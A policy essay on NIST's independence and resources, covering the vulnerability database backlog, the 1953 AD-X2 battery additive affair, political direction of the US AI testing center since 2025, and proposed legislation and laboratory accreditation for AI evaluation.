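NIST processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but annual submissions had risen 263% since 2020, according to NIST (2026). The inspector general expects more than 60,000 submissions in 2026, or more than 5,000 a month, and NIST had never processed flaws faster than 5,000 a month. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

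On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every software security flaw. It still lists them all, but it promptly adds details only to those that meet its criteria, which favor flaws that attackers are already using and flaws in critical software. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that came with one.

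Others had already begun to fill the gap. CISA started its own program in May 2024, the year after it last funded NIST's, and used the same contractor. The two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000. CISA soon stopped identifying affected products, so NIST is the only federal source for that information. Some users bought commercial data or analyzed the flaws themselves. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organizations in the reporting program were supplying severity scores with their reports.

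The inspector general recommended that NIST do less scoring and estimated that this would free about $800,000 over two years. Two of its own specialists, scoring the same flaw separately, gave identical assessments only 12% of the time. That test was strict because two assessments can differ in one detail and still produce similar scores. NIST argued that companies might understate the severity of flaws in their own products, but it gave the inspector general no evidence of this. The change was sensible given the backlog, but NIST now does much less independent checking and relies more on scores that can come from the companies responsible for the flaws.

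More money would have solved only some of the National Vulnerability Database's problems. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and waited until March 2025 to use CISA's data because its system couldn't show which agency had done the work. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) calls for better coordination between agencies as well as modern infrastructure.

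### Whether a small budget keeps NIST trustworthy

Some people see an advantage in small budgets because they force an agency to choose what matters most, and because a small laboratory is less threatening to companies than a large one. Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board that the cuts were "forcing a very focused discussion on prioritization". His laboratory has reduced the backlog for certifying encryption products from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. But David Hawes, who runs the certification program, said at the same meeting that the progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff, CyberScoop reported. NIST's 30 most recent reviews still took an average of 348 days.

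An overloaded agency is likely to give up independent checks first, because someone else is usually willing to supply an answer. NIST relied on the NSA's judgment of Dual_EC when it had no elliptic curve specialist, and it now often accepts other organizations' severity scores for security vulnerabilities. An AI center without enough testers or computers would face similar pressure to accept developers' own test results.

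Charging for tests would raise money but could make this dependence worse. The Visiting Committee has discussed earning more from NIST's calibrations and industrial data. That could work for calibrations, because a laboratory that pays for one usually wants an accurate result, but an AI developer would often prefer a favorable one. Since testing is voluntary, the developer could stop paying after a bad result. Money from Congress has its own political risks, but no single developer can withdraw it.

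OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. Companies may want a well-funded center partly because it can't regulate them, but the money would still be useful. Even without an increase, the center could afford some hidden test questions of its own. If experts charged $1,000 per question, 500 questions would cost $500,000, or 5% of its budget.

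## The AD-X2 battery additive affair

No single company can cut off NIST's funding, but a company that dislikes a finding can appeal to the politicians who oversee it. The manufacturer of a battery additive called AD-X2 did this in the early 1950s, after NBS found that the product didn't work. In March 1953 the Secretary of Commerce forced out NBS's director, Allen Astin. Scientists got Astin his job back within five months, but the two agencies that had relied on NBS's tests dropped their cases against AD-X2, and it stayed on sale.

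### The product and NBS's policy

A lead-acid battery produces current by turning the lead and lead dioxide on its plates into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. If a battery stands discharged for a long time, the fine crystals of lead sulfate grow into a hard mass that the acid can barely penetrate. This is called sulfation. Alternating slow charging with discharging can still revive the battery.

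Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, advertised that AD-X2 would restore about 70% of discarded sulfated batteries. NBS found that the powder was about 47% magnesium sulfate and 43% sodium sulfate, and the rest was water, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, *A Unique Institution* (Passaglia and Beal, 1999). The two sulfates are Epsom salts and Glauber's salt with most of the water driven off. Ritchie had the support of Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley professor who had co-written a standard textbook on thermodynamics.

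NBS had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1931 it said so in a leaflet that named no brands. Its policy was to test commercial products only when another government agency asked, with rare exceptions, and to leave publication of the results to that agency. Competitors could complain if NBS praised a brand, and the manufacturer could complain if NBS criticized it. Tests for agencies with regulatory powers, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Post Office, cost less than $25,000 a year, about 0.05% of NBS's spending.

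Ritchie had a fair complaint about this policy. The leaflet condemned all additives, including those NBS had never examined, and a manufacturer who wanted a test to clear his product couldn't get one.

### Pressure from 28 senators

In December 1948 Senator William Knowland of California asked NBS to test AD-X2. Edward Condon, the NBS director, declined. The next month NBS's battery chief, George Vinal, tested it anyway on one new battery and one old one. He saw no benefit and told nobody outside NBS, so Ritchie could go on complaining that NBS had condemned AD-X2 without a test.

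In July 1950 Condon let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against misleading advertising, publish an NBS statement that named AD-X2. The group distributed 50,000 copies. The official history correctly describes the permission as a departure from policy, but later contradicts this by concluding that NBS had followed its policy throughout.

Magazines took Ritchie's side and his sales rose, but sales fell by almost half during 1951 after NBS published a fuller report, Circular 504. Ritchie then got his distributors to write to their senators. Between July and December 1951, 28 senators and one representative sent NBS 40 letters. By early 1952 the Post Office, the FTC, the small business committees of both houses and Senator Richard Nixon had all asked for tests.

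### The test of June 1952

Astin, who had succeeded Condon, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's procedure, hoping Ritchie would then accept the result. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes the test. NBS obtained 25 heavy-duty batteries that had been in storage for about four years. Ritchie approved 16 of them, which NBS rewired to make 32 six-volt batteries. Astin, with a helper from outside the battery laboratory, used random numbers to choose half of the 32 for treatment. Nobody who charged, measured or inspected the batteries knew which ones he had chosen.

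After about four days of charging, NBS discharged 22 of the batteries and took the other ten apart. Nine judges, including Ritchie, compared the plates and couldn't tell treated from untreated. The table gives the average output in this test and in later ones on car batteries:

| Average output, in watt-hours | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| June 1952 test, 11 batteries of each kind | 208.3 | 205.9 |
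| Same batteries, portion delivered at 300 amperes | 126.0 | 132.5 |
| Discarded car batteries, 27 cells of each kind | 171.8 | 185.2 |
| New car batteries at high current, 9 cells of each kind | 195.2 | 247.4 |

The treated batteries' small advantage in the first row could easily be due to chance. At 300 amperes, roughly the current needed to start an engine, they performed worse by a statistically significant margin, and NBS concluded that AD-X2 slightly harmed batteries in heavy use.

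NBS's statisticians also looked at the acid's specific gravity (its density relative to water), which rises as a battery charges. It rose by an average of 0.214 in five untreated trays of batteries and 0.198 in five treated ones. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten trays as the untreated group, only seven give that group a total rise this large. If AD-X2 had no effect, a result this unfavorable to it would occur by chance about 3% of the time (7/252).

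Ritchie rejected the test. His procedure called for replacing some acid with water whenever the specific gravity passed 1.280, and NBS had raised the limit to 1.325. NBS had good reason, because AD-X2 itself raises the specific gravity, so the lower limit could have led to diluting only the treated batteries. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to the change, but nobody had put the agreement in writing, and Ritchie called the change "ruinous". NBS therefore lost most of the benefit of using his procedure.

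NBS kept testing. Its April 1953 report covers 86 batteries, while the official history gives 126 for the tests from March 1952 to early May 1953.

### Why a finding of no effect is hard to defend

One part of the June 1952 test compared the output of six treated batteries with that of six untreated ones. The treated batteries produced 5 watt-hours more on average, with a standard error of 12. The plausible range for the additive's effect therefore ran from a loss of 19 watt-hours to a gain of 29. Since the batteries averaged about 206 watt-hours, these figures alone couldn't rule out an improvement of as much as 14%.

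A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose AD-X2 really added 10%, or about 21 watt-hours. To count as significant, the measured difference would have needed to exceed about two standard errors, or 24 watt-hours. This comparison would have missed the improvement about 60% of the time, and more often if we allow for the small number of batteries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement, NBS would have needed about 130 batteries instead of 12.

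The seller of a useless product can therefore always ask for one more test. But Ritchie claimed that AD-X2 revived dead batteries, and even a small test should detect an effect that large. He also claimed that it made batteries last two and a half times as long, which was harder to check in a few weeks. To judge that claim, NBS relied partly on chemistry. It had found, for example, that AD-X2 didn't help lead sulfate dissolve.

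NBS's position would have been easier to defend if the bureau had first agreed with Ritchie on the smallest improvement that would matter to a customer, then tested enough batteries to detect it. The same applies to AI uplift studies, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

### The fraud order and Astin's dismissal

In October 1952 the Post Office held a hearing on whether Ritchie was using the mail for fraud. Astin and seven colleagues testified, and Ritchie stayed away.

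In December the Senate Select Committee on Small Business issued a press release in which its consultant, the chemist Keith Laidler, wrote that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had proved AD-X2 valuable. The MIT team had not concluded this. It had worked with very dilute acid, and one member wrote that he couldn't connect the effects he saw with any benefit in normal use. The press release omitted his comment. NBS could reproduce only one of MIT's eight findings, that treated batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging. An ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect.

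The Post Office issued a fraud order on 24 February 1953 and began returning Ritchie's mail to senders. It suspended the order three days later at the request of the new Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks. Weeks was a businessman who had promised to help business, and a company on whose board he sat had used AD-X2 on an old battery and liked the result. His assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered NBS to stop giving the public information about battery additives. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

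A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that NBS was not objective enough "because they discount entirely the play of the market place". Newspapers attacked him for this. His better argument was that NBS's findings could lead to a fraud order or an advertising case, even though NBS had no authority to approve or condemn products. If NBS made a mistake, a small company could hardly afford to fight the government.

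### The campaign to keep Astin

On the morning of Weeks's testimony, Drew Pearson's column in the Washington Post and about 300 other newspapers attributed Astin's dismissal to political influence. According to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024), the press had portrayed Ritchie as the victim until then, but now portrayed Astin that way.

Nearly 400 NBS employees threatened to leave, as Schooley recounts in *Allen V. Astin*. The government had to take this seriously because 85% of NBS's work was for defense. The associate director in charge of weapons research warned in a memo that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile program.

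Scientific societies protested too, although many physicists were reluctant to get involved in politics. Martin (2025), a historian of science, quotes a colleague's advice to Enrico Fermi, then president of the American Physical Society, to "stay out of politics but protest" against political judgments of science. On 8 April the society's executive committee warned that the affair would make it harder to recruit scientists to government.

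The Visiting Committee had the most direct influence. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review NBS's work on AD-X2. Detlev Bronk, the Academy's president and a member of the committee, refused to organize the review unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. But Martin found that the committee's members had earlier had doubts about Astin and had considered using the crisis to get a director they liked better.

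### Laboratory and field evidence at the Senate hearings

The Senate committee heard from Ritchie and Astin in June. Its chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking why experienced owners of vehicle fleets would reorder a useless product for years. He and his fellow Republicans trusted mechanics who handled batteries every day at least as much as a laboratory. They had some grounds for this, since NBS had run no field tests of its own and its experiments had lasted much less than a battery's lifetime. Harold Weber, who had led the MIT tests, also testified but took no position. Of the 12 witnesses besides these three, 11 supported AD-X2.

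Astin answered that a fleet owner's experience would be meaningful if he treated half his batteries, left the other half untreated, used them all in the same conditions and checked them every month. None of the satisfied customers had done that. The Army had compared treated and untreated batteries in working vehicles, 200 in all, and found no benefit. Astin also argued that laboratory tests were more practical, because differences in use make field results harder to interpret.

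He was right that the tests needed controls, but he never gave Thye a good explanation for the repeat orders, saying only that finding one would take market research. Martin points out that NBS scientists already had a plausible explanation. The instructions for AD-X2 told customers to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly, which can help a weak battery even without the powder. NBS could have had mechanics follow the instructions with and without AD-X2, which would have given the senators the kind of evidence they trusted.

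NBS began a small trial in service that July, at the request of the Academy's reviewers. It treated three of six randomly chosen batteries in its own power supply. After ten and a half years, the treated batteries had on average only 3.5% of the capacity of the others. The sample was very small, but the difference was very large. The result came about a decade too late to influence the dispute.

Senator Homer Ferguson suggested that NBS was in effect regulating products, since other agencies acted on its results. Astin replied, "we are a fact finding organization", and said the other agencies did the regulating. His answer was legally correct, but Ferguson was asking about influence, and much of NIST's influence still comes from other agencies acting on its results.

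### What the scientists won and lost

In August Weeks announced that Astin would stay for good. He had asked the Visiting Committee for candidates, and it had unanimously recommended keeping Astin. The Academy didn't report until 30 October, so its findings can't have been the reason, although Bronk's control over the review had saved Astin's job in April. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reports that the Academy's committee called NBS's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit".

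The Post Office had already canceled the fraud order on 20 August, citing disagreement among experts and a lack of proof that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone. APS News notes that Weeks never officially conceded that NBS was right about AD-X2.

The FTC brought its own case in 1954. After 103 sessions, its hearing examiner decided that users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. Ritchie then advertised that the government had tested and approved AD-X2, and in 1960 the FTC ordered him to stop.

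Martin concludes that the scientists won a political and institutional victory that didn't depend on the strength of their factual claims. Martin's *Acid Test* (2025) adds that they gained influence by stressing that they were apolitical. This fits the record well, though the Post Office's decision was less of a defeat for NBS than it looks, because a seller who sincerely believes in a useless product may not be committing fraud. NBS lost more clearly in the FTC case, where the examiner weighed controlled experiments against testimonials and found neither more convincing.

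### The Kelly committee

Weeks also commissioned a review of NBS as a whole, led by Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and a member of the Visiting Committee. Kelly's committee thought weapons research had grown too large relative to NBS's other work. On its advice, the government moved four divisions with about 2,000 people from NBS to the Army and Navy in September 1953. This let NBS concentrate on measurement, but it also removed many of the employees whose threats to resign had caused alarm. Later directors probably had less bargaining power as a result.

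The committee called the decline in NBS's basic programs since 1950 "tragic" and urged the government to expand them, but the money was slow to come. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* says the agency had to rebuild its core work while its own appropriation was falling, and credits the Soviet satellites of 1957 with eventually helping to increase that appropriation.

On the committee's recommendation, scientific societies also began appointing advisers to review each part of NBS every year. The committee wanted the Secretary to share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, so that the director could focus on the science. NBS eventually stopped this testing.

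### Which protections were law and which were custom

The law gave Astin little protection against dismissal. The Senate had confirmed him, but he served at the President's pleasure, and civil service rules didn't cover his position. The Visiting Committee's legal standing gave its members a recognized role in the dispute, but no power to block a dismissal. Bronk's leverage came from the Academy's freedom to decline the review.

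Custom had protected NBS's directors until then. No administration had asked one to leave before Astin, although Condon had resigned in 1951 after years of attacks from the House Committee on Un-American Activities. People treated the job as a professional one, and the previous Secretary had chosen Astin from three candidates suggested by the Academy. Weeks could ignore this custom without breaking any law, and he backed down only because so many people objected.

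No law or custom kept NBS's findings available. Weeks withdrew Circular 504, and the official history contains no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on it. NBS's April 1953 report carried a notice that only the Department of Commerce could release it. NIST approved the report for public release on 9 October 2015.

In June 1953 the physicist Gaylord Harnwell proposed making NBS an independent agency if its place in the Department of Commerce exposed it to commercial pressure. Congress passed no law in response to the affair. NBS stayed in the department, and the President could still dismiss its director at will.

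## Political direction of the AI center since 2025

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has changed the AI center's priorities, dropped a new director within days, reportedly stopped the center's public reports on AI models and drawn its officials closer to the White House. There is no public sign that anyone at the center has lost a job over a test result, whereas in 1953 a Secretary of Commerce forced out NBS's director after an unwelcome finding.

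### Setting priorities and interfering with results

An elected government may decide what its laboratories work on, but NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), an internal order, limits that right. Under the order, political appointees have "legitimate obligations in setting research priorities", but they shouldn't use them to suppress findings that may affect companies or other interests. The order defines political interference as interference in scientific work that is done by political officials or for political reasons, goes against accepted methods, and has no scientific justification.

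A Secretary who tells the center to test models for hacking skills instead of bias in hiring is setting priorities, but one who sees a hacking score and orders the center to change it is interfering. Decisions about who runs the center and what it may publish are harder to classify because they can change what the public learns without altering the data. It helps to ask whether officials made the decision before they knew the result, and whether they would have made it if the result had been different.

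### The mission and the partner agreements

The first changes came through the center's agreements with outside researchers. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium a revised research agreement. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from members. It also dropped work on labeling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. In the new agreement, NIST told members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's position in AI.

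The Secretary's June 2025 statement then narrowed the center's risk work to dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and in July the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework. These actions changed the government's priorities, but the Biden administration had set priorities too.

The request to reduce ideological bias could turn into interference more easily than the other requests. It is reasonable to measure a model's political slant, but the score depends heavily on who decides which answers are neutral. Political officials would largely determine the result if they supplied the approved answers, though there is no public evidence that they have done so. If NIST wrote and published the questions, outsiders could judge whether they were fair.

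### Three leaders between April and July 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday, 20 April 2026. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post story in which unnamed people said the White House forced him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic.

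The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it wouldn't drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, a federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power.

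The Commerce Department described Burns's departure more mildly. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The outlet's later story, *SCOOP*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job.

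Burns would have overseen tests of his recent employer's models, which was a legitimate concern, but the usual ethics rules could have kept him out of those tests. If the Post is right, the White House objected to the company itself, which is hard to reconcile with the NIST order's instruction to choose scientists for their knowledge, experience and integrity. The dismissal didn't interfere with a finding, since Burns had no time to produce one. But it showed other candidates that they could lose the job for having worked at the wrong company, and few companies give people experience with the most advanced models.

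Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he was resigning after three months in the job, and the Commerce Department confirmed it. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the center still had no permanent leader in early November. Raman has more standing in the department than Burns or Fall had, but he also runs the rest of NIST.

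### The halt to public reports on models

In early June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (as relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. It says the halt was to last until the government had carried out the president's 2 June order on AI security, which shifts evaluations toward a classified process. The Standing is an anonymous news tracker and seems to confuse the roughly 40 evaluations the center had completed with the much smaller number it had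 published, so these details need better evidence.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

The center still publishes guidance on how to test AI models, but it apparently no longer publishes its own findings on how particular models perform. Since June, NIST has issued its drafts on designing AI assessments and on uplift studies, and Scale AI has published the DualChem scores.

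Security is a reasonable argument for the halt. If a report showed that a new model was unusually good at breaking into power grids, foreign spies would know which model to steal, and criminals would know which safeguards to attack. This argument is strongest for unreleased models and much weaker for models that anyone can download, because foreign governments can test those themselves. Developers also publish their own test results when they release a model, so the halt mainly deprives the public of independent results to compare with them.

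Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on China, raised another effect of the halt in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and also asked about its lack of permanent leadership. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had directed the center to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", and the September 2025 report on DeepSeek had included some.

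The loss of these reports makes it less likely that officials simply wanted to protect American companies, because criticism of Chinese models suited the administration. A general rule against publishing explains the loss better. But hiding the finding that a Chinese model repeats Beijing's propaganda does little for national security, because anyone can check it by asking the model questions.

### Reporting to the White House

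The center is formally part of NIST, whose powers belong to the Secretary of Commerce, but in practice the White House has had a growing role. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

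A senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, the month Burns left and roughly two months before the publication halt. If this is right, the October plan made an existing arrangement more visible. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

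Trump added another layer of authority in early October by naming four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. One of them, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is also to coordinate AI policy across the government. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. The center could now get instructions from Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton, which makes it harder for Congress to know whom to hold responsible. Khanna sent his questions about publication to Lutnick, although the instruction may have come from the White House.

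The administration says the change is meant to improve coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The department's handling of the June export controls on Anthropic's models makes this explanation believable. Officials who might take a product off the market should be able to consult the people who tested it.

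Some people also think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. The center has already become more prominent. CyberScoop reported in July that the White House had made the center's work one of the main ways to judge which models represent a big jump in hacking or other abilities. More money is less certain, since Congress sets the budget and NIST had already asked for an increase before the October reports.

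Prominence inside the White House also differs from NIST's usual authority. A president can use a confidential briefing delivered overnight, but a hospital or bank choosing an AI model needs results that it can read and others can check. The center no longer seems to provide them.

### The scientific integrity order of August 2026

The Commerce Department's scientific integrity rules apply to all its agencies, including NIST. On 19 August 2026 the department replaced a version dated 15 January 2025, from the last days of the Biden administration. The table compares the current text, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), with the provisions of the old version described in NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* and the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025).

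| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of scientific integrity | Honest, objective practice, with "protection from inappropriate influence" as a hallmark | A similar definition without that hallmark |
| Interference | A ban on shaping scientific work against accepted methods or without scientific justification | No such ban |
| Release of findings | A commitment that nobody would suppress, delay or alter them for political purposes | No such commitment |
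| Independent review | Review of facilities, methods and other work, as appropriate | No such provision |
| Integrity officers | One in each bureau | One for the department, who reports to the Deputy Secretary |
| Diversity and inclusion | Requirements for hiring scientists and producing data | None |

The new order still prohibits fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Falsification includes leaving out results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate. An official who deleted a bad score from a report would probably violate the order, but one who kept the whole report secret might not, because the record inside the government would still be accurate. The order's definition of integrity also includes transparency, but only in general terms.

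Anyone who suspects a violation can complain in writing. If an agency doesn't have its own procedure, the department's integrity officer has 14 days to decide whether the complaint deserves an investigation. If it does, the officer picks a panel of five employees, including a lawyer and three subject experts. The panel has 120 days to investigate and another 30 to report. The officer then has seven days to make the final decision, so a case can take almost six months. Complaints about people who work directly under the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary go to the inspector general.

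NIST has long had its own procedures, and the department lets agencies keep theirs if they don't conflict with the new order. A complaint about the center would therefore normally go to NIST's integrity officer, who works in the agency Raman runs. The order covers only those political appointees and outside partners who are connected with the department. Kratsios and Cairncross work at the White House, so an employee who thought one of them had suppressed a finding couldn't use this procedure against him.

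The revision probably had little to do with AI. NPR noted that it was dated one day after the Census Bureau, another Commerce agency, published an unusual report on voting by noncitizens. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the bureau, said the change "eliminates the guardrails against political interference" in the department's data. A separate federal rule still requires statistical agencies to produce impartial data, but NIST is not a statistical agency.

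The department had begun replacing the old rules much earlier. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on "Gold Standard Science", which the Department of Commerce presented as a response to falsified data, results that others couldn't reproduce, and perceived politicization under earlier administrations. The department also objected to the diversity requirements in its January 2025 rules. According to a notice in the US Geological Survey's *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*, the order put agencies back under the policies they had on 19 January 2021 until they wrote new ones. So the Commerce Department's ban on political interference was in effect for at most about four months, and had lapsed more than a year before the department deleted it.

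None of the administration's stated reasons explains why the department had to remove the ban on suppressing findings. It could have kept the ban while removing the diversity requirements and adding its new rules on reproducible research. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump’s Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* argues that the executive order lets political appointees decide what counts as a violation and label inconvenient research as misconduct. The new department order does exclude honest error and differences of opinion from misconduct.

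The Commerce Department itself says the executive order also requires agencies to publish influential scientific information unless the law restricts it. The halt to the center's reports is hard to reconcile with that requirement, except where the findings are classified or contain company secrets.

NIST's 2024 internal order is stronger than the department's. It forbids suppressing findings for political purposes and bars censorship and unreasonable delay in the process for clearing publications. It is unclear whether the order is still in force. In August 2025 NIST was updating its integrity rules to match the president's order. Its web page on integrity, updated that month, no longer mentions protection from inappropriate influence, but still says that research should be free of political allegiances.

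### Whether officials have muted the findings

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. The concern is reasonable given how many protections have weakened, but there is little evidence that officials have altered findings. Nobody has publicly produced a changed score or a rewritten conclusion, and no employee has publicly said that an official demanded either.

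The center's researchers could apparently still reach conclusions that were awkward for their superiors. By Anthropic's account, they praised its safeguards in June while the Commerce Department was keeping the company's newest models off the market.

The publication halt comes closest to interference. It withholds findings without changing them and seems to apply regardless of what they are, so it looks more like a security policy than an attempt to hide a particular result. But the case for a temporary pause weakens the longer it lasts. The White House said in August that it had finalized its testing framework, and in early November there was still no sign that the center had resumed its reports.

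The risk would increase if officials began to approve reports one at a time. Suppose the center tests ten models and finds serious problems in four. If it published every report, readers would see problems in 40% of the models. If officials withheld three of the four unfavorable reports, that share would fall to one in seven, or 14%. Every published score would still be correct, so an investigator looking for falsified data would find none.

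## Proposals to change the AI center's powers and home

The White House has easily redirected the AI center, partly because no statute establishes it or sets its duties. Several bills in Congress would make it a permanent part of NIST. Other proposals would leave more testing to accredited private evaluators, require developers to provide access to their models and records, or move the center closer to the president and the security agencies.

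### Writing the center into law

The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. As introduced, it would place a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center would test American and foreign models for risks to national and economic security, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and help NIST's laboratories write guidelines. It would have 180 days to define which systems count as "frontier". The committee added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI that does AI research.

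The bill keeps NIST's non-regulatory method almost intact. The center's director would have no power to make or enforce rules and would have to consult developers before publishing any guideline. No government could use information a developer gave the center to regulate that developer's related activities. The same protection applies to information companies share with NIST about cyber risks to critical infrastructure. But it would not cover a developer when another company supplied the information, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models began with a report from Amazon.

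The bill would do less to limit political control of the center. A Secretary of Commerce could no longer abolish it by announcement during the five years before the law expired. But the Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations when appropriate, so the law wouldn't have prevented this year's halt to public reports. A stronger version would require publication by a deadline, except for classified or proprietary details.

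The bill authorizes $20 million a year, about twice what the center gets now, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but didn't want to endanger the bill.

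Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on expert hires. Under that cap, the center could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay scales, at salaries up to the vice president's official rate of about $290,000. With benefits at 37% of salary, 15 experts at that rate would cost about $6 million a year. If half of the $20 million went to staff, the remaining $4 million would pay for about 20 people at the current average cost. The center would then have about 35 employees, only ten more than the earlier estimate of what its present budget can support. But it could compete for some people it now has no chance of hiring.

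Critics can object that the bill makes permanent a body that any developer can refuse to work with. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI endorsed a similar bill in 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Supporters see the voluntary approach as a strength. In the Office of Sen. Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a software trade association praises the government's "singular convening power" and says that NIST lacks resources. Obernolte responded to the critics by putting compulsory duties in a separate bill.

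The 2024 bill passed the same committee but never became law. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have a rival bill that would also establish the center inside NIST, and create prize competitions and places to test new technology with the national laboratories. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that the senators' 2024 version cleared committee but was left out of the annual defense bill after several Republicans objected. One of them, Ted Cruz, now chairs the committee that has to consider the new version.

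House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### How NIST accredits private laboratories

In other fields NIST already supervises private testers, through the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which dates from 1976. The laboratories that test encryption products need its accreditation, for example. The process has six steps:

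1. NIST sets up a program for a field, often because Congress or another agency has asked for one. It consults laboratories and their customers, then publishes technical requirements that add to an international standard for testing laboratories.
2. A laboratory applies, pays a fee and submits its written procedures.
3. Assessors who know the field visit the laboratory. They question the staff, watch them carry out tests and check that their instruments have traceable calibrations.
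4. In many fields, the laboratory also tests samples whose correct results NVLAP knows and the laboratory doesn't.
5. If the assessors find faults, the laboratory has 30 days to correct them or explain how it will.
6. NVLAP issues a certificate that lists exactly which tests the laboratory is competent to perform. The laboratory renews it every year, and assessors return after the first year and every two years after that.

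Accreditation would let a small AI center supervise many more tests than it could run. The center could adapt the hidden samples in step 4 by training 20 flaws into an open-weight model and counting how many each laboratory found. A laboratory that found 16 would clearly be better than one that found six, but the test couldn't show whether it was better than one that found 14.

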